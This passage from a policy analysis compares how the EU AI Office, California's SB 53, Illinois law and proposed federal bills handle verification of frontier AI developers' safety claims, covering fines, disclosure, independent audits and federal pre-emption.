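The Commission's power to evaluate models is the best way in either regime to check a company's unsupported claim that its model is below a risk threshold. The Commission's experts could rerun the hacking tasks, giving the model tools and more attempts, and see whether it crosses the threshold. They could also write new tasks, in case the company's were too easy. In California, the attorney general would mainly try to prove what the company knew and said.

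The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies when turnover is below €500 million. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code. But because the Code is voluntary, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself or a failure to cooperate.

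In late August 2026, the AI Office used the mildest of these powers, requesting information without accusing anyone of breaking the rules. A fine would take longer because the Commission must first share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The requests still matter for test claims because a company that overstated its results in a Model Report would now have to correct the claim or repeat it under threat of a penalty.

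How often the Commission uses its stronger powers will depend on staffing and political will as well as law. Evaluating one advanced model properly could take several weeks and require scarce experts, while developers release new versions every few months. The AI Office will probably have to choose a few important claims to test and accept most others based on the developers' documents.

### Is disclosure enough?

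Supporters of SB 53 see disclosure as a way to learn what later rules should require. Ziosi and colleagues, in a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure lets a government gather evidence before it decides. John Bailey argues similarly in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

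Two developments already provide some evidence for this view, and neither required an audit. Critics could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because the company had published both the framework and a system card that admitted the gap. The argument over what "Critical" means also exposed a definition that lawmakers could now improve.

Disclosures are useful evidence only if they are accurate and detailed. SB 53 lets companies choose what to test and summarise the results, so officials could gather years of reports and still not know which company had tested most thoroughly. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step and want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

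Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball of the advisory group is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at California's OES, which receives companies' confidential summaries. The report discloses these moves, which don't show that its arguments are wrong. The moves show how few experts there are on these rules, and this shortage also makes it harder to find independent auditors.

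The Midas Project mainly objects that companies assess themselves. A developer chooses the threshold, designs the test, decides whether the model passed and writes the public account. A defender of SB 53 could reply that this differs from voluntary self-assessment because the law bans false statements and protects employees who expose a lie. Both provisions should deter outright fraud.

Whistleblower protections do much less about the more common problem of developers judging their own models too generously. After a weak test, a team can sincerely believe that its model is below a threshold, and no whistleblower would see anything to report. An outsider who repeated the test with better tools might find the error. The Midas Project therefore has the stronger argument about threshold claims.

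Requiring outside checks has its own problems. A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an audit of paperwork can make a poor test look credible. There may also be too few competent auditors. BSA, a trade group for software companies, argued that a state-specific framework for verification organisations "remains premature". But it welcomed August 2026 amendments to SB 813 that removed a proposed state standards commission, dropped plans for state safety standards and made clear that verification was optional.

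BSA has a point about timing, since a state that approves auditors before anyone agrees on good methods could endorse bad methods. But SB 813 requires the agency to use existing standards where practicable and to revise its criteria as methods improve. Illinois will also need qualified auditors from January 2028, whether or not the methods are mature. Waiting could leave companies to choose among auditors that no government has vetted.

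Developers also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. The burden of reporting on safety tests looks modest so far. National Law Review estimates that the Illinois Act covers only a handful of companies. All three states use much the same definitions, so one good system card could satisfy most of their reporting rules.

Other differences do create work. A company has 15 days to report most critical safety incidents in California but 72 hours in Illinois, so it will probably have to design its procedures around the shorter deadline. The Illinois audit also adds a new cost. Even so, both industry and safety advocates supported the Act, according to National Law Review.

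### Federal pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt these state laws, meaning replace them with a national one. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it or that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

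In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal SB 53 by itself. The administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that.

The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to National Law Review, it would create a uniform national standard requiring model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm.

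In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still grappling with these questions, and suggested that California's experience could inform its answer. The state laws therefore still matter, but companies have to plan for the possibility that Congress will override them.

The effect of a federal law on outside checking would depend on which rules Congress chose. A national standard copied from SB 53 would not require audits, and if it also barred states from requiring more, it would cancel Illinois's audit requirement. That is why Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed using SB 53 as the federal model. A law that included the FRONTIER Act's audits could instead extend them to developers across the country, including those in California.

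To protect its audit requirement, Illinois lets companies follow a federal law instead of the state's only if the federal law requires equally strict audits. California's similar option covers only incident reporting. Neither provision would keep a state's rules in force if Congress explicitly overrode them.
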